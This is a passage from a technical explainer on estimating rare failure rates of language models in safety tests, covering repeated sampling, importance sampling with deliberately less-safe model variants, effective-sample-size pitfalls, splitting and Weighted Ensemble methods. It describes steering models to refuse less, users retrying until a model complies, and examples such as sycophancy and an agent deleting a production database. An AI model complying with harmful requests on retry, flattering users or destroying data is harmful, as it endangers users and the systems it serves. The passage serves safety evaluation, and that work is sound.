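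Broadwater also observes that estimates become stable after 20 to 50 answers per prompt and suggests stopping there. That is reasonable for failure rates of several per cent but bad advice for rare failures. If a prompt fails once in 1,000 answers, its first 50 answers will contain no failures about 95% of the time, so the estimate will look stable at zero.

The failures were concentrated in a few prompt-model combinations, which may be the most informative result. In the shorter paper's shallow test, 14.4% of all answers were failures, but 81.7% of the combinations had none in three answers. In the remaining combinations, therefore, about 79% of answers failed. This is much closer to Model B's pattern than to Model A's, as expected at temperature 0, where repeated answers tend to be alike.

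### Why three answers can label a prompt but not clear it

In a study first published in December 2025, Larsen measured how often models respond inconsistently to the same request. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got answers with different labels.

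Some of this variation comes from mixing temperatures. Among five answers at temperature 1, the labels disagreed on 13% to 24% of requests, and at temperature 0 they disagreed on 5% to 12%. Greedy decoding, used at temperature 0, should by definition produce the same text every time, but Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text all five times for only 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18%. The judge also added some noise by occasionally giving identical answers different labels.

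The models' answers varied most on requests where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests.

Larsen estimated how many answers a tester needs by treating the majority label of all 20 Llama 3.1 8B answers to each request as the truth and checking how often smaller samples agreed with it. One answer agreed for 92.5% of requests, three for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%. In the abstract of the October 2026 revision, Larsen recommends more answers at higher temperatures, but still advises at least three per prompt in the conclusion.

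Three answers are reasonable for that purpose, because a majority label is meant to leave out rare failures. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a request 5% of the time and refuses otherwise. The correct majority label is "refusal", and three answers will produce it 99.3% of the time. But 86% of the time, all three answers will be refusals. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 3/p answers, where p is the probability of failure. That is 60 answers for this request and 3,000 for one with a failure probability of 0.1%.

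Taking the majority can erase failures that the test has found. Suppose a tester collects three answers per prompt and records a failure only if at least two are harmful. Model A's expected failure rate then drops from 0.1% to 0.0003%, while Model B's stays at 0.1%. To measure a failure rate from several answers per prompt, testers should average the results instead.

Larsen also calculated how many attempts a persistent user would need to get a compliant answer. Among the 454 prompt-model combinations with at least one compliant answer, the median expected number of attempts was two. That corresponds to a model complying about half the time, so the warning applies to borderline requests. A request with a failure probability of 0.1% would produce 20 clean answers about 98% of the time, and the calculation would then exclude it.

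### Dividing a fixed budget

In practice, new prompts are not free, since someone has to write them and check that they belong in the test. Let c_p be the cost of a new prompt and c_a the cost of an answer, including the judge. A textbook result from survey sampling gives the number of answers per prompt that estimates the mean most precisely for a given budget:

k = √[(c_p / c_a) × (1 − ρ) / ρ].

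Here ρ is the within-prompt correlation from the previous section, which is 0 for Model A and 1 for Model B. If a prompt costs $5 and an answer costs one cent, the best number of answers per prompt is about 22 when ρ is 0.5 and about 7 when ρ is 0.9. Small models can be much cheaper to run. Broadwater puts the cost of 11,250 judged answers at 95 cents, and at that price the best number for ρ = 0.5 rises to about 240.

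Repeated sampling can also help in paired comparisons of two models. On most of the capability tests that Wang examined, more of the noise left after pairing came from randomness in the answers than from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing the models and averaging repeated answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. The balance between the two sources of noise could be different for near-perfect safety scores, where most answers to most prompts are the same.

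*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that, for some statistics and a fixed total number of human ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could make comparisons between models more reproducible than rating more items. This is probably because those statistics depend on the whole distribution of responses to each item, which a few responses describe poorly. The formula above applies only to plain averages.

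Asking the same judge to score the same answer again usually adds little. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed judgments of 141 answers to AILuminate prompts. Random variation between repeated judgments contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score, while differences connected with the choice of judge contributed 73%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, asking every question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that added new questions first and then varied their wording.

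A tester can also adjust the number of repeats during the test. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, send more queries to the items whose scores vary most. Their method is for judge scores, but the same idea would help to estimate a mean failure rate on a fixed list of prompts. It would not help to find rare failures, because it favors prompts that fail about half the time, which have the highest variance. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 answers needs the most queries, but it will look constant after a short trial and receive few more.

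A tester with 100,000 answers to spend and 20,000 different prompts could proceed as follows:

1. Collect one answer to every prompt at the temperature that users get, and calculate the mean failure rate from these answers alone. Suppose that 20 of them are failures, a rate of 0.1%.
2. Collect 20 new answers to each of the 20 prompts that failed. When failures are rare, the share of these 400 answers that fail is a rough estimate of ρ, because a prompt's chance of being in this group is proportional to its failure probability. The share would be about 0.1% for a model like A and 100% for a model like B.
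3. If the share is high, spend most of the remaining budget on new prompts, using the formula for k if they are expensive. Try rewordings of the failed prompts as well, but keep the results out of the mean, since these prompts are no longer a fair sample.
4. If users or automated agents can retry, reserve part of the budget for depth. Choose some prompts at random, including ones that have not failed, and add any on which a failure would be especially serious. Decide on the smallest failure probability p that matters and collect 3/p answers to each.

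For p = 0.1%, step 4 takes 3,000 answers per prompt, so the 79,600 answers left after step 2 would cover 26 prompts. Even if those 26 were chosen at random and none produced a failure, roughly one in nine of the other prompts could still have a failure probability above 0.1%. For p = one in a million, a single prompt would take three million answers, 30 times the budget.

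## Estimating small failure probabilities by importance sampling

Importance sampling can measure a one-in-a-million failure probability without millions of answers. The tester draws answers from a proposal, a distribution in which failures are common, and weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. If the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in a million attempts and the proposal gives it once in a hundred, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. A good proposal can reduce the number of answers needed to a few hundred, but a bad one usually makes the estimate too low, and the data may contain no sign of the error.

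### The weighted estimate

The quantity to estimate is again the per-prompt failure probability, p(x) = Σ P(y | x) · J(x, y), where J is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the proposal, instead of the model, gives answer y. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q gives

p(x) = Σ Q(y | x) · [P(y | x) / Q(y | x)] · J(x, y).

The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight, w(y). The sum is now an average over answers from the proposal, so the tester can estimate it by drawing k answers, y₁ to yₖ, and calculating

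p̂ = [w(y₁)J(x, y₁) + … + w(yₖ)J(x, yₖ)] / k.

Each failure adds its weight to the total, and every other answer adds zero. The expected value of each answer's contribution is p(x), so the average contribution is an unbiased estimate of p(x) for any number of answers.

Importance sampling works only if the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can. The tester never draws a failure with Q = 0, so the estimate converges to a value that is too low. Angell and colleagues require the proposal to be able to produce every answer the original can, which is a slightly stronger condition. Language models meet it in principle because they give every token some probability, but software that cuts off the least likely tokens can violate it. The tester also has to calculate P with the temperature and other settings that users get.

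The best possible proposal is

Q*(y | x) = P(y | x) · J(x, y) / p(x).

The ideal proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as the original model. Every weight then equals the failure probability p(x), so a single answer gives the exact result. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because its formula contains that unknown probability. A practical proposal should approximate it by failing often and producing the original model's failures in roughly the same proportions.

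### A proposal that works

Suppose a model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 answers. The tester samples from a proposal whose answers fail half the time, and every failure has the same weight, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 250 of 500 sampled answers fail, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which is the true rate. If 240 fail, the estimate is 0.000096.

With equal weights, the only uncertainty is in the number of failures. If r is the proposal's failure rate, the relative error is

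√[(1 − r) / (kr)],

which is about 4.5% for r = 0.5 and k = 500. Naive sampling has the same formula with r = 0.0001, so it needs about 5 million answers to do as well. The proposal has cut the work by a factor of 10,000.

### A proposal that misses half the failures

Now suppose the model fails in two ways. In half of its failures, it answers the harmful request immediately. In the other half, it opens with a refusal and then helps anyway. The proposal produces immediate failures very often but produces a delayed one only once in 10,000 answers.

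| Kind of failure | Probability under the model | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Delayed | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

The support condition holds, because the proposal can produce both kinds, and the estimator is still unbiased. But most runs of 500 answers contain no delayed failure at all:

| Delayed failures in the run | Share of runs | Typical estimate, as a multiple of the truth |
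|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 10.5 |
| 2 or more | 0.1% | 20.5 or more |

In about 95% of runs, the tester sees about 250 equally weighted failures and calculates a relative error of 4.5%. The 95% interval runs from about 46 to 54 failures per million answers, but the true figure is 100. A single delayed failure adds 0.5/500 = 0.001 to the estimate, ten times the true probability. The average over all runs is correct only because of these rare overestimates. Repeating the procedure several times and taking the median to remove outliers therefore makes the result worse.

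The true relative error is about 224%, fifty times the apparent one. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate in a way that shows where this comes from. In a slightly simpler form, their result is

(relative error)² = (1 − r + v) / (kr),

where v is the variance of the weights among the proposal's failures, divided by the square of their mean. The first example has v = 0. Here v is about 1,250, almost all of it due to an output that the tester usually never sees.

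Measured by its variance, this faulty proposal is still four times as efficient as naive sampling. It needs about 250,000 answers for a relative error of 10%, while naive sampling needs a million. But the proposal can mislead a tester who stops at 500 answers. A naive sample of that size would contain no failures about 95% of the time, and the tester would know that the result established little beyond an upper limit of 0.6%. With the proposal, the same tester would see hundreds of failures and get a narrow interval that excludes the true probability. The size of the error also depends on how much of the failure probability the proposal misses. If delayed failures made up 99% of it, a typical run would give an estimate a hundred times too low.

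There is a well-known rule of thumb for how many answers are enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that in fairly general settings the number is about exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. For a rare failure, D compares the ideal proposal with the actual one:

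D = the average of ln(Q*/Q) over failures drawn from the original model.

In the example, Q*/Q is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for immediate failures and 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000 for delayed ones. The average logarithm is 4.26, and exp(4.26) is about 71. By the rule of thumb, 71 answers should be roughly enough, but even 500 are clearly too few.

The rule fails here because the two logarithms are so far apart that their average is close to neither. Chatterjee and Diaconis's full theorem allows for such a spread, and Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, have since found the exact condition, which is that Q*/Q must be small compared with the number of answers for nearly all failures that the original model would produce. Half of the failures in the example have a ratio of 5,000, so the tester needs many times 5,000 answers. In practice, nobody can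 calculate the ratio for a failure that has never turned up.

### Effective sample size

The usual check on importance sampling is the effective sample size, the number of ordinary samples that would give an equally precise result. Testers estimate it from the weights with the formula that also measures the cost of weighting prompts by prevalence:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

If k answers have equal weights, the result is k. If one weight dwarfs the rest, it is close to 1.

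The formula does detect some bad proposals. *Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) estimates the chance that a ten-task software project with random task lengths, planned to take 15 days, will take more than 70. Owen first made every task four times as long on average. The effective sample size was 4.9 out of 10,000, and one sample carried 43% of the total weight. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 samples, this gave a probability of 3.2 in 100,000, with a relative error of about 1% and about 1/1,200 the variance of naive sampling.

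But the formula for effective sample size uses only the weights in the sample. In a run with no delayed failures, all 250 or so failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size is also about 250, the highest possible value. In a run with one delayed failure, it falls to about 1.1. A tester who relies on this check will rightly distrust the few runs that contain a delayed failure, because their estimates are ten times too high. But the tester will also accept the other runs, whose estimates leave out half of the failure probability.

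Calculating the effective sample size over all 500 answers is no better. If the harmless answers all have a weight of about 2, the result is about 250 whether or not the run contains a delayed failure, because a single weight of 0.5 hardly matters among so many larger ones. Another common check, that the weights of all the answers should average about 1, also fails because the missing failures lower the expected average by only 0.00005.

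*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces such problems to the approximations behind the formula. The formula ignores which event the tester wants to measure. If the proposal is identical to the original model, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size equals the number of answers, even for an event so rare that none of them contains it. The effective sample size also never falls below 1, so it can't reveal an estimator with infinite variance. The paper suggests including the event in the weights, which for a safety test means using only failures. This improves the measure, but as the example shows, it still can't detect failures that are absent from the sample. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes a related fault in methods that combine several proposals, where all the proposals can collapse onto the same region while the weights still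 look normal.

A low effective sample size is therefore a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is right. A better test is to repeat the estimate with a differently built proposal. If the two proposals favour different kinds of failure, their estimates will probably disagree. The tester can then draw from a mixture of both, calculating each weight from the mixture's probabilities. Owen recommends giving every failure mode its own component in such a mixture, and mentions work on electrical grids with about 5,000 ways to fail. However, the tester can only include failure modes they already know about.

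### A less safe variant of the model as the proposal

For language models, an obvious source of failures is a less safe version of the same model. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal computations while it writes, without retraining it, so that it refuses harmful requests less often. Strengthening the change produces more failures, but it also makes the answers less like the original model's, so the importance weights vary more.

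They use two techniques to keep the proposal close to the original. The first is mixing, where the proposal draws each token from a blend of the two models. If α is the original model's share of the blend, no token can have a weight above 1/α. But an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so for an answer of 100 tokens with α = 0.5, the limit is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Mixing guarantees that the proposal can produce any answer the original can, but the limit on an answer's weight is too high to be useful.

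Owen describes a safer version, the defensive mixture, which chooses between the two distributions once per sample. For a language model, this means choosing once per answer, which limits the weight of a whole answer to 1/α. This still gives only modest protection when failures are rare. With α = 0.1 and 500 answers, a single failure with the maximum weight of 10 would add 0.02 to the estimate, which is 200 times a true probability of one in 10,000. The mixture guarantees a result at least about as good as naive sampling with a tenth of the answers.

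The other technique, switching, uses the less safe variant to generate the first part of an answer and the original model to generate the rest. After the switch, the ratio of token probabilities is 1, so only the opening tokens affect the weight. This stops the weights from spreading further as the answer gets longer.

The proposal now has three settings: the strength of the change, the share of the original model in the blend, and the point at which the original takes over. To choose them, Angell and colleagues adapt the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for rare events. It looks for the member of a family of proposals with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal one. Since the ideal proposal is proportional to P · J, this means choosing the settings φ that minimise

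L(φ) = −(1/k) Σ w(yᵢ) · J(x, yᵢ) · ln Q_φ(yᵢ | x).

The answers yᵢ come from a pilot run that generates each answer with randomly chosen settings, and their weights correct for that choice. The formula favours settings that give a high probability to the failures in the pilot run, especially those the original model is most likely to produce. The tester can compare combinations of settings by computing the probabilities each gives to the existing answers, without generating new ones. Angell and colleagues ran the search on 10% of the prompts and used the best settings for all of them.

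The search uses only the failures found in the pilot run, so it can miss others. In an example from Owen, two independent numbers are drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the event occurs if either exceeds 6. After ten rounds of 1,000 samples, the cross-entropy method had settled on one of these two equally likely possibilities, and its estimate was about half the true probability. The method worked when the event required both numbers to exceed 6, which leaves only one region to find.

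### How accurate the estimates are

Angell and colleagues tested their method on the five small models and 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. They drew 1,000 answers per request from the proposal and compared the estimates with naive estimates from 10,000 answers. Most agreed well, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than naive sampling for the same accuracy. They also report that 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

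That last claim is hard to check against 10,000 naive answers. If a model fails once in 10,000 times, the naive reference contains one failure on average and none in 37% of cases, so its relative error is about 100%. Agreement with the reference shows at most that the estimate is roughly the right size. The comparison also leaves out requests with no failures in the reference run. If the true probability were one in 100,000, only about 10% of requests would remain, and the reference would be at least ten times too high for all of them. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the references are noisy for the rarest failures. The saving may well be larger than 10 to 20 times for those failures, but this experiment can't show it.

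The method sometimes gives much smaller estimates, such as five in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request. The experiment could not confirm that estimate or the earlier one of one in eight million for Llama-3.1-8B. A very low estimate can mean that the model really is that safe on the prompt, or that the proposal produces failures the original model never would and misses the ones it would produce. Since missed failures usually make an estimate too low, such figures are best read as "too rare to measure here".

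High estimates are much easier to confirm. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues used naive sampling to check the paraphrase with the highest estimate. In 100 answers to each prompt, Llama-3.1-8B failed at least once on 11% of the original requests and 61% of these paraphrases. Phi-4 did so on 5% and 31%, respectively. The method is therefore useful for choosing which prompts to examine more closely, even where the exact probabilities are uncertain.

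Importance sampling also worked for failures unrelated to harmful requests. Angell and colleagues measured sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, and hallucination, which means making up facts. For each trait they used 20 leading but harmless questions, such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and another language model judged whether each answer was coherent and showed the trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer failure. That fits the theory, because the relative error of naive sampling grows as failures become rarer, while a good proposal keeps producing them. But the researchers chose questions that provoke these failures often enough to measure, so the results are weak evidence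 of the rates in ordinary conversation.

Building the proposal requires the model's weights. Developers can do this for their own models, but outside testers can do it only for models with published weights. Angell and colleagues suggest that later methods might need only the token probabilities and the ability to write the start of an answer, which some services might be more willing to offer.

Mistakes by the judge also distort the estimate more than they do in naive sampling. In the worked example with equal weights, a typical harmless answer has a weight of about 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of a failure. If the judge wrongly flags one such answer in a run of 500, the estimate rises by 0.004, or 40 times the true probability. A tester should therefore read the flagged answers with the largest weights before trusting the estimate.

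### Iterative Unalignment

The cross-entropy method can't choose between settings if the pilot run contains no failures. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by training the proposal with a separate signal that doesn't depend on seeing any. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, was published in September 2026. It starts from a copy of the original model and adjusts the copy's weights in small steps to increase

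S − λR.

S is a score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is that a certain word appears in the text, S is the word's log-probability averaged over all positions, so training can raise S even if the word never appears in the sampled text. R measures how far the copy's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's, summed over the whole answer, and λ sets the balance between S and R.

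The proposal is useful only if λ is well chosen. If λ is too low, the copy concentrates on a few easy ways to produce the event and misses the others, as in the example with delayed failures. If it is too high, the event stays rare. Yang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during training, raising it when the effective sample size falls below a target. They say the effective sample size can't show that the proposal covers failures nobody has seen, so they use it only as a rough guide. After training, they freeze the copy, draw fresh answers from it and calculate the weighted estimate.

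Most of their tests use events whose probability they could establish independently. For the appearance of a single token, they ran the original model normally and added up the probability of that token at each position until it first appeared. Every text contributes to this reference value, even if it doesn't contain the token, so with about a million texts they could measure a probability of four in a billion to within about 1%. No similar method exists for harmful answers, so the tests use words instead.

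The evaluation covers 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). The rarest event had a probability of around one in a billion. The table shows some of the results for GPT-2 Small, given as the number of texts needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. The last column also accounts for training the proposal.

| Event | Probability | Naive sampling | Iterative Unalignment | Saving in computing time |
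|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token in 50 tokens (average of ten events) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,100 | 949 times |
| Three words in order, rarest case | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three words in any order, rarest case | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three words in order, commonest case | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |

For single tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the average saving was more than 800-fold at every length and accuracy level shown. Based on Yang and colleagues' timings, naive sampling for the events in the top row would take about 25 days on one GPU, while Iterative Unalignment takes about 37 minutes on average, including about 18 minutes of training.

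For common events, that training takes more compute than it saves. In the bottom row, Iterative Unalignment needs fewer texts than naive sampling but about 60 times as much compute. For three words in order, the two methods needed equal compute at a probability somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 30,000. The training must also be repeated, because each proposal is for one event and one prompt, whereas Angell and colleagues use one setting for a whole set of prompts. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adds that a proposal built for one definition of the event may fail if the tester later changes the definition.

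The reduction in the number of texts needed looks so large partly because the estimate only has to be within a factor of ten, which is too coarse to distinguish a model that fails once in a million answers from one that fails five times as often. With only 128 texts per estimate, the error was larger. Its 95th percentile was 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15, across the 60 GPT-2 Small events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million. Such an estimate would still be accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion one, whereas 128 ordinary texts would almost certainly contain no events.

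Yang and colleagues measure errors in orders of magnitude because bad estimates can score well on the usual measure, mean squared error. An estimate can be thousands of per cent too high but at most 100% too low, so mean squared error can penalize overestimates far more than underestimates. For one token with a probability of about one in ten billion, their estimates were badly scattered and mostly too low, yet by mean squared error this event showed the greatest improvement over naive sampling. Comparisons of rare-event methods should include how often each method underestimates, because underestimating is the more dangerous error for a safety score.

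The method's performance on real failures would depend on the score S. A score that is too broad wastes some answers on harmless text, but one that leaves out some kinds of failure can make the proposal neglect them, and the penalty R can't restore them. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring the delete command when the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting important data, since this can't happen without that command. They tested the idea on a small scale by using a proposal trained for one word on events that also required other words. The estimates were still usable, but the error grew with the mismatch.

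### Larger models and longer tasks

Neither paper reports a result for a frontier model. The largest model in either is Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and Angell and colleagues left out models that reason before they answer. Iterative Unalignment's advantage was smaller on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2 Small. For texts of 10 tokens and the same range of probabilities, it needed about 1,450 samples on Gemma-2 and 350 on GPT-2 Small. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary may be part of the reason. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, and the method could work well on a model a hundred times larger. But better-trained models may fail in less predictable ways, which would make it harder to find a proposal that covers all their failures.

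Neither group tested long agent tasks, although Yang and colleagues cite an agent that deletes a production database as a reason for their work. Their longest texts have 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues provide a formula for conversations with several turns but did not test it. The tester multiplies the weights from all the model's turns. The user's messages don't affect the weight as long as the same simulated user writes them for both models.

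Long tasks are likely to be a serious obstacle for importance sampling because the weights of all the tokens are multiplied together. Suppose that each token's weight varies by about 10% around an average of 1, independently of the others. The effective sample size then shrinks by about 1% with every token. After 50 tokens, 1,000 weighted answers are as informative as about 600 answers sampled from the original model. After 1,000 tokens, it takes about 21,000 weighted answers to match a single answer from the original model, and an agent may write far more than 1,000 tokens in one task. Switching back to the original model after a few tokens would limit how much the weights vary. But if the failure depends on a decision late in the task, a small change at the start may not make it more common.

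## Splitting, random walks and extrapolation as other estimators

Splitting avoids importance sampling's problem with long answers, because the original model generates every token and the tester only decides which partial answers to continue more often. Other estimators take a random walk through complete answers, or fit a distribution to the model's internal state and extrapolate into the distribution's tail.

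### A rare event as a chain of likelier steps

Suppose a tester can score how close an answer has come to a failure. The tester sets rising thresholds on this score, L₁ to L₆, with L₆ marking a failure. An answer that reaches one threshold has also passed all the lower ones, so the failure probability is a product:

P(failure) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × P(L₃ | L₂) × … × P(L₆ | L₅).

Each factor after the first is the chance that an answer reaches a threshold, given that it reached the one before. If there are six factors and each is one in ten, their product is one in a million.

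To estimate the factors, the tester draws 1,000 ordinary answers, of which about 100 reach L₁. The tester keeps only those, copies them until there are 1,000 answers again, and randomly rewrites parts of the copies without letting any score fall below L₁. About 100 of the new answers reach L₂, and the tester repeats the process from there.

Each factor has a relative error of √[0.9 / (1,000 × 0.1)], or 9.5%, by the formula for naive sampling. If the six errors are independent, their squares add up, so the product has a relative error of √6 × 9.5%, or about 23%. The six steps use 6,000 answers in total. With naive sampling, the tester would expect 0.006 failures in 6,000 answers and would need about 18.5 million answers to be as precise.

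Real runs do worse than this because copies of the same survivor resemble each other until rewriting has changed them thoroughly. As a result, 1,000 answers descended from 100 survivors carry less information than 1,000 independent answers.

Splitting also needs a score that rises before a failure happens. A yes-or-no judge gives every harmless answer the same score, so there is no way to set a threshold between an ordinary answer and a failure. In Yang and colleagues' example of an agent that deletes important data, anyone can check whether the data is gone, but there is no natural scale for how close the agent came to deleting it.

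The ideal score for a partial answer would be the probability that it ends in a failure. Calculating it would mean adding up the probabilities of all the continuations that fail, and there are far too many possible continuations to check. Before the first token, this score is the failure probability the tester set out to estimate. A tester could train a second model to predict the score, but if the original model fails once in a million answers, a million ordinary answers would provide about one failure to learn from. In practice, testers use a rough substitute, such as a classifier's toxicity score.

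### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Researchers have used Weighted Ensemble sampling since 1996 to simulate rare molecular events, such as two proteins binding. Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models in October 2026. Unlike the scheme above, which discards every low-scoring answer, Weighted Ensemble keeps some of them and adjusts their weights.

The method starts many answers to the same prompt at once and gives them equal weights that add up to 1. After every few tokens, it pauses, sorts the partial answers into groups, and gives each group about the same number of places. It fills each group's places by drawing its members at random in proportion to their weights, so it may copy some partial answers several times and drop others. The group's total weight stays the same and is divided equally among its new members. The model then continues all the partial answers as usual. The final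 estimate is the total weight of the answers that the judge labels as failures.

Suppose 100 partial answers each have a weight of 0.01. After 20 tokens, 98 have begun to refuse and two have begun to comply. If each group is resampled to 50 answers, each refusing answer has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196 and each complying one has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If 10 of the 50 complying answers end in failures and none of the refusing ones do, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4%. Naive sampling would have had only the two original complying answers to continue, and would probably have found no failures.

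The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups. Take a partial answer with weight w in a group with total weight W and n places. Each place goes to this answer with probability w/W, and each copy has a weight of W/n. The expected total weight of its copies is therefore

n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w,

which is what it was before. Copying and dropping thus leave every partial answer's expected weight unchanged, and all the new text comes from the original model.

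A single run can still be far off. If one of the refusing answers in the example went on to help, it would add almost two percentage points to an estimate of 0.4%. Liu and colleagues show that for large samples the variance depends on how similar the chances of failing are within each group. If a group's members are alike, the choice of which ones to copy hardly affects the estimate. With poorly chosen groups, the method can be less efficient than naive sampling.

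Partial answers are hardest to group well early on, when a toxicity classifier has little text to score. Liu and colleagues therefore group them first by the model's internal activations, which can contain early signs of how an answer will turn out, and later by the classifier's score.

Their first test used a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. For one prompt, about a girl who finds a huge old cabinet, a reference run of about a million stories gave a 1 in 80,000 chance of a toxic story. Each method then had 14,336 stories per estimate, repeated 40 times. The figures for naive sampling and the efficiency of the two rival methods do not appear in the paper, but they follow from its published results:

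| Method | Spread of the estimates (1 = the reference probability) | Runs that estimated zero | Efficiency (naive sampling = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | 2.4 | 84% | 1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 3.5 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampling | 3.0 | 10.9% | 0.6 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 5.6 | 91.2% | 0.2 |
| Weighted Ensemble, toxicity score only | 3.9 | 5.9% | 0.4 |
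| Weighted Ensemble, activations then toxicity score | 1.6 | 2.9% | 2.2 |

The best version of Weighted Ensemble sampling was about twice as efficient as naive sampling, a modest gain for a method designed for rare events. The version that used only the toxicity score seldom returned zero, but its estimates varied more than those of naive sampling, so a run that finds failures can still give an inaccurate estimate. Liu and colleagues put more emphasis on how close each method's average came to the reference. The best version in the table came within 4%, compared with 10.5% and 34.7% for the two competing methods. Those differences mean little, because the reference is based on only 13 toxic stories and is uncertain by about 28%.

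The second test used harmful requests from StrongREJECT, with 1,024 answers per estimate and five repetitions. These are the average estimates for Llama-3.1-8B on three requests:

| Request | Reference (10,000 answers) | Weighted Ensemble | Angell and colleagues' method | Failures expected in 1,024 ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 1.79% | 27 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 2.13% | 39 |
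| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.57% | 2.6 |

Weighted Ensemble sampling came closest each time, but these failures are too common to need a special method. For the first two requests, naive sampling with 1,024 answers would have been at least as precise. Weighted Ensemble sampling had a clear advantage only for illegal goods, where its estimates had less than half the spread expected from naive sampling. The comparison may also be unfair to the rival method, because only 0.4% to 2.3% of the answers from its proposal were harmful. That is about the same rate as for the original model, and a working proposal should produce harmful answers often.

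A stronger argument for the method is that its samples remain useful if the definition of a failure changes. For another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event about 6.6 times as likely. With the old samples, the two rival methods underestimated the new probability by about 60%, because they had concentrated on the most toxic stories. Four versions of Weighted Ensemble sampling were off by 1% to 14%. Being able to reuse samples would matter to a developer whose usage policy changes between releases.

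Too much copying can make sampling less efficient. Yang and colleagues tried a form of twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which also copies promising partial answers, on ten single-token events with probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion. On average it was only 0.87 times as efficient as naive sampling. Repeated copying had left most of the texts descended from a few high-scoring openings. Weighted Ensemble sampling partly protects against this by keeping at least one member of every group.

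### Random walks through complete answers

A tester can also start from a complete answer and change it step by step, favouring changes that raise the score. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a distribution using a random walk. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) borrows the approach from physics and chemistry.

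At each step, the method cuts the current answer at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then either moves to the new answer or stays with the old one. The walk should visit each answer y with a probability proportional to

P(y | x) · exp(λ · g(y)),

where g is the score and λ sets how strongly the walk favours high scores. If λ is 0, the walk produces the model's ordinary answers. For answers of a fixed length, the model's own probabilities cancel out of the rule for accepting a change. The walk always accepts a higher score, and accepts a lower one with probability exp(−λ × the drop in score). With λ = 1, it accepts a drop of 2 about 14% of the time.

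A walk with a large λ finds many high-scoring answers, but it doesn't show how rare they are under the original model. Dorman and colleagues therefore run several walks with different values of λ and combine them using the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, a technique from computational chemistry. It gives each answer the weight

w(y) = 1 / [α₁ exp(λ₁ g(y))/Z₁ + … + α_K exp(λ_K g(y))/Z_K],

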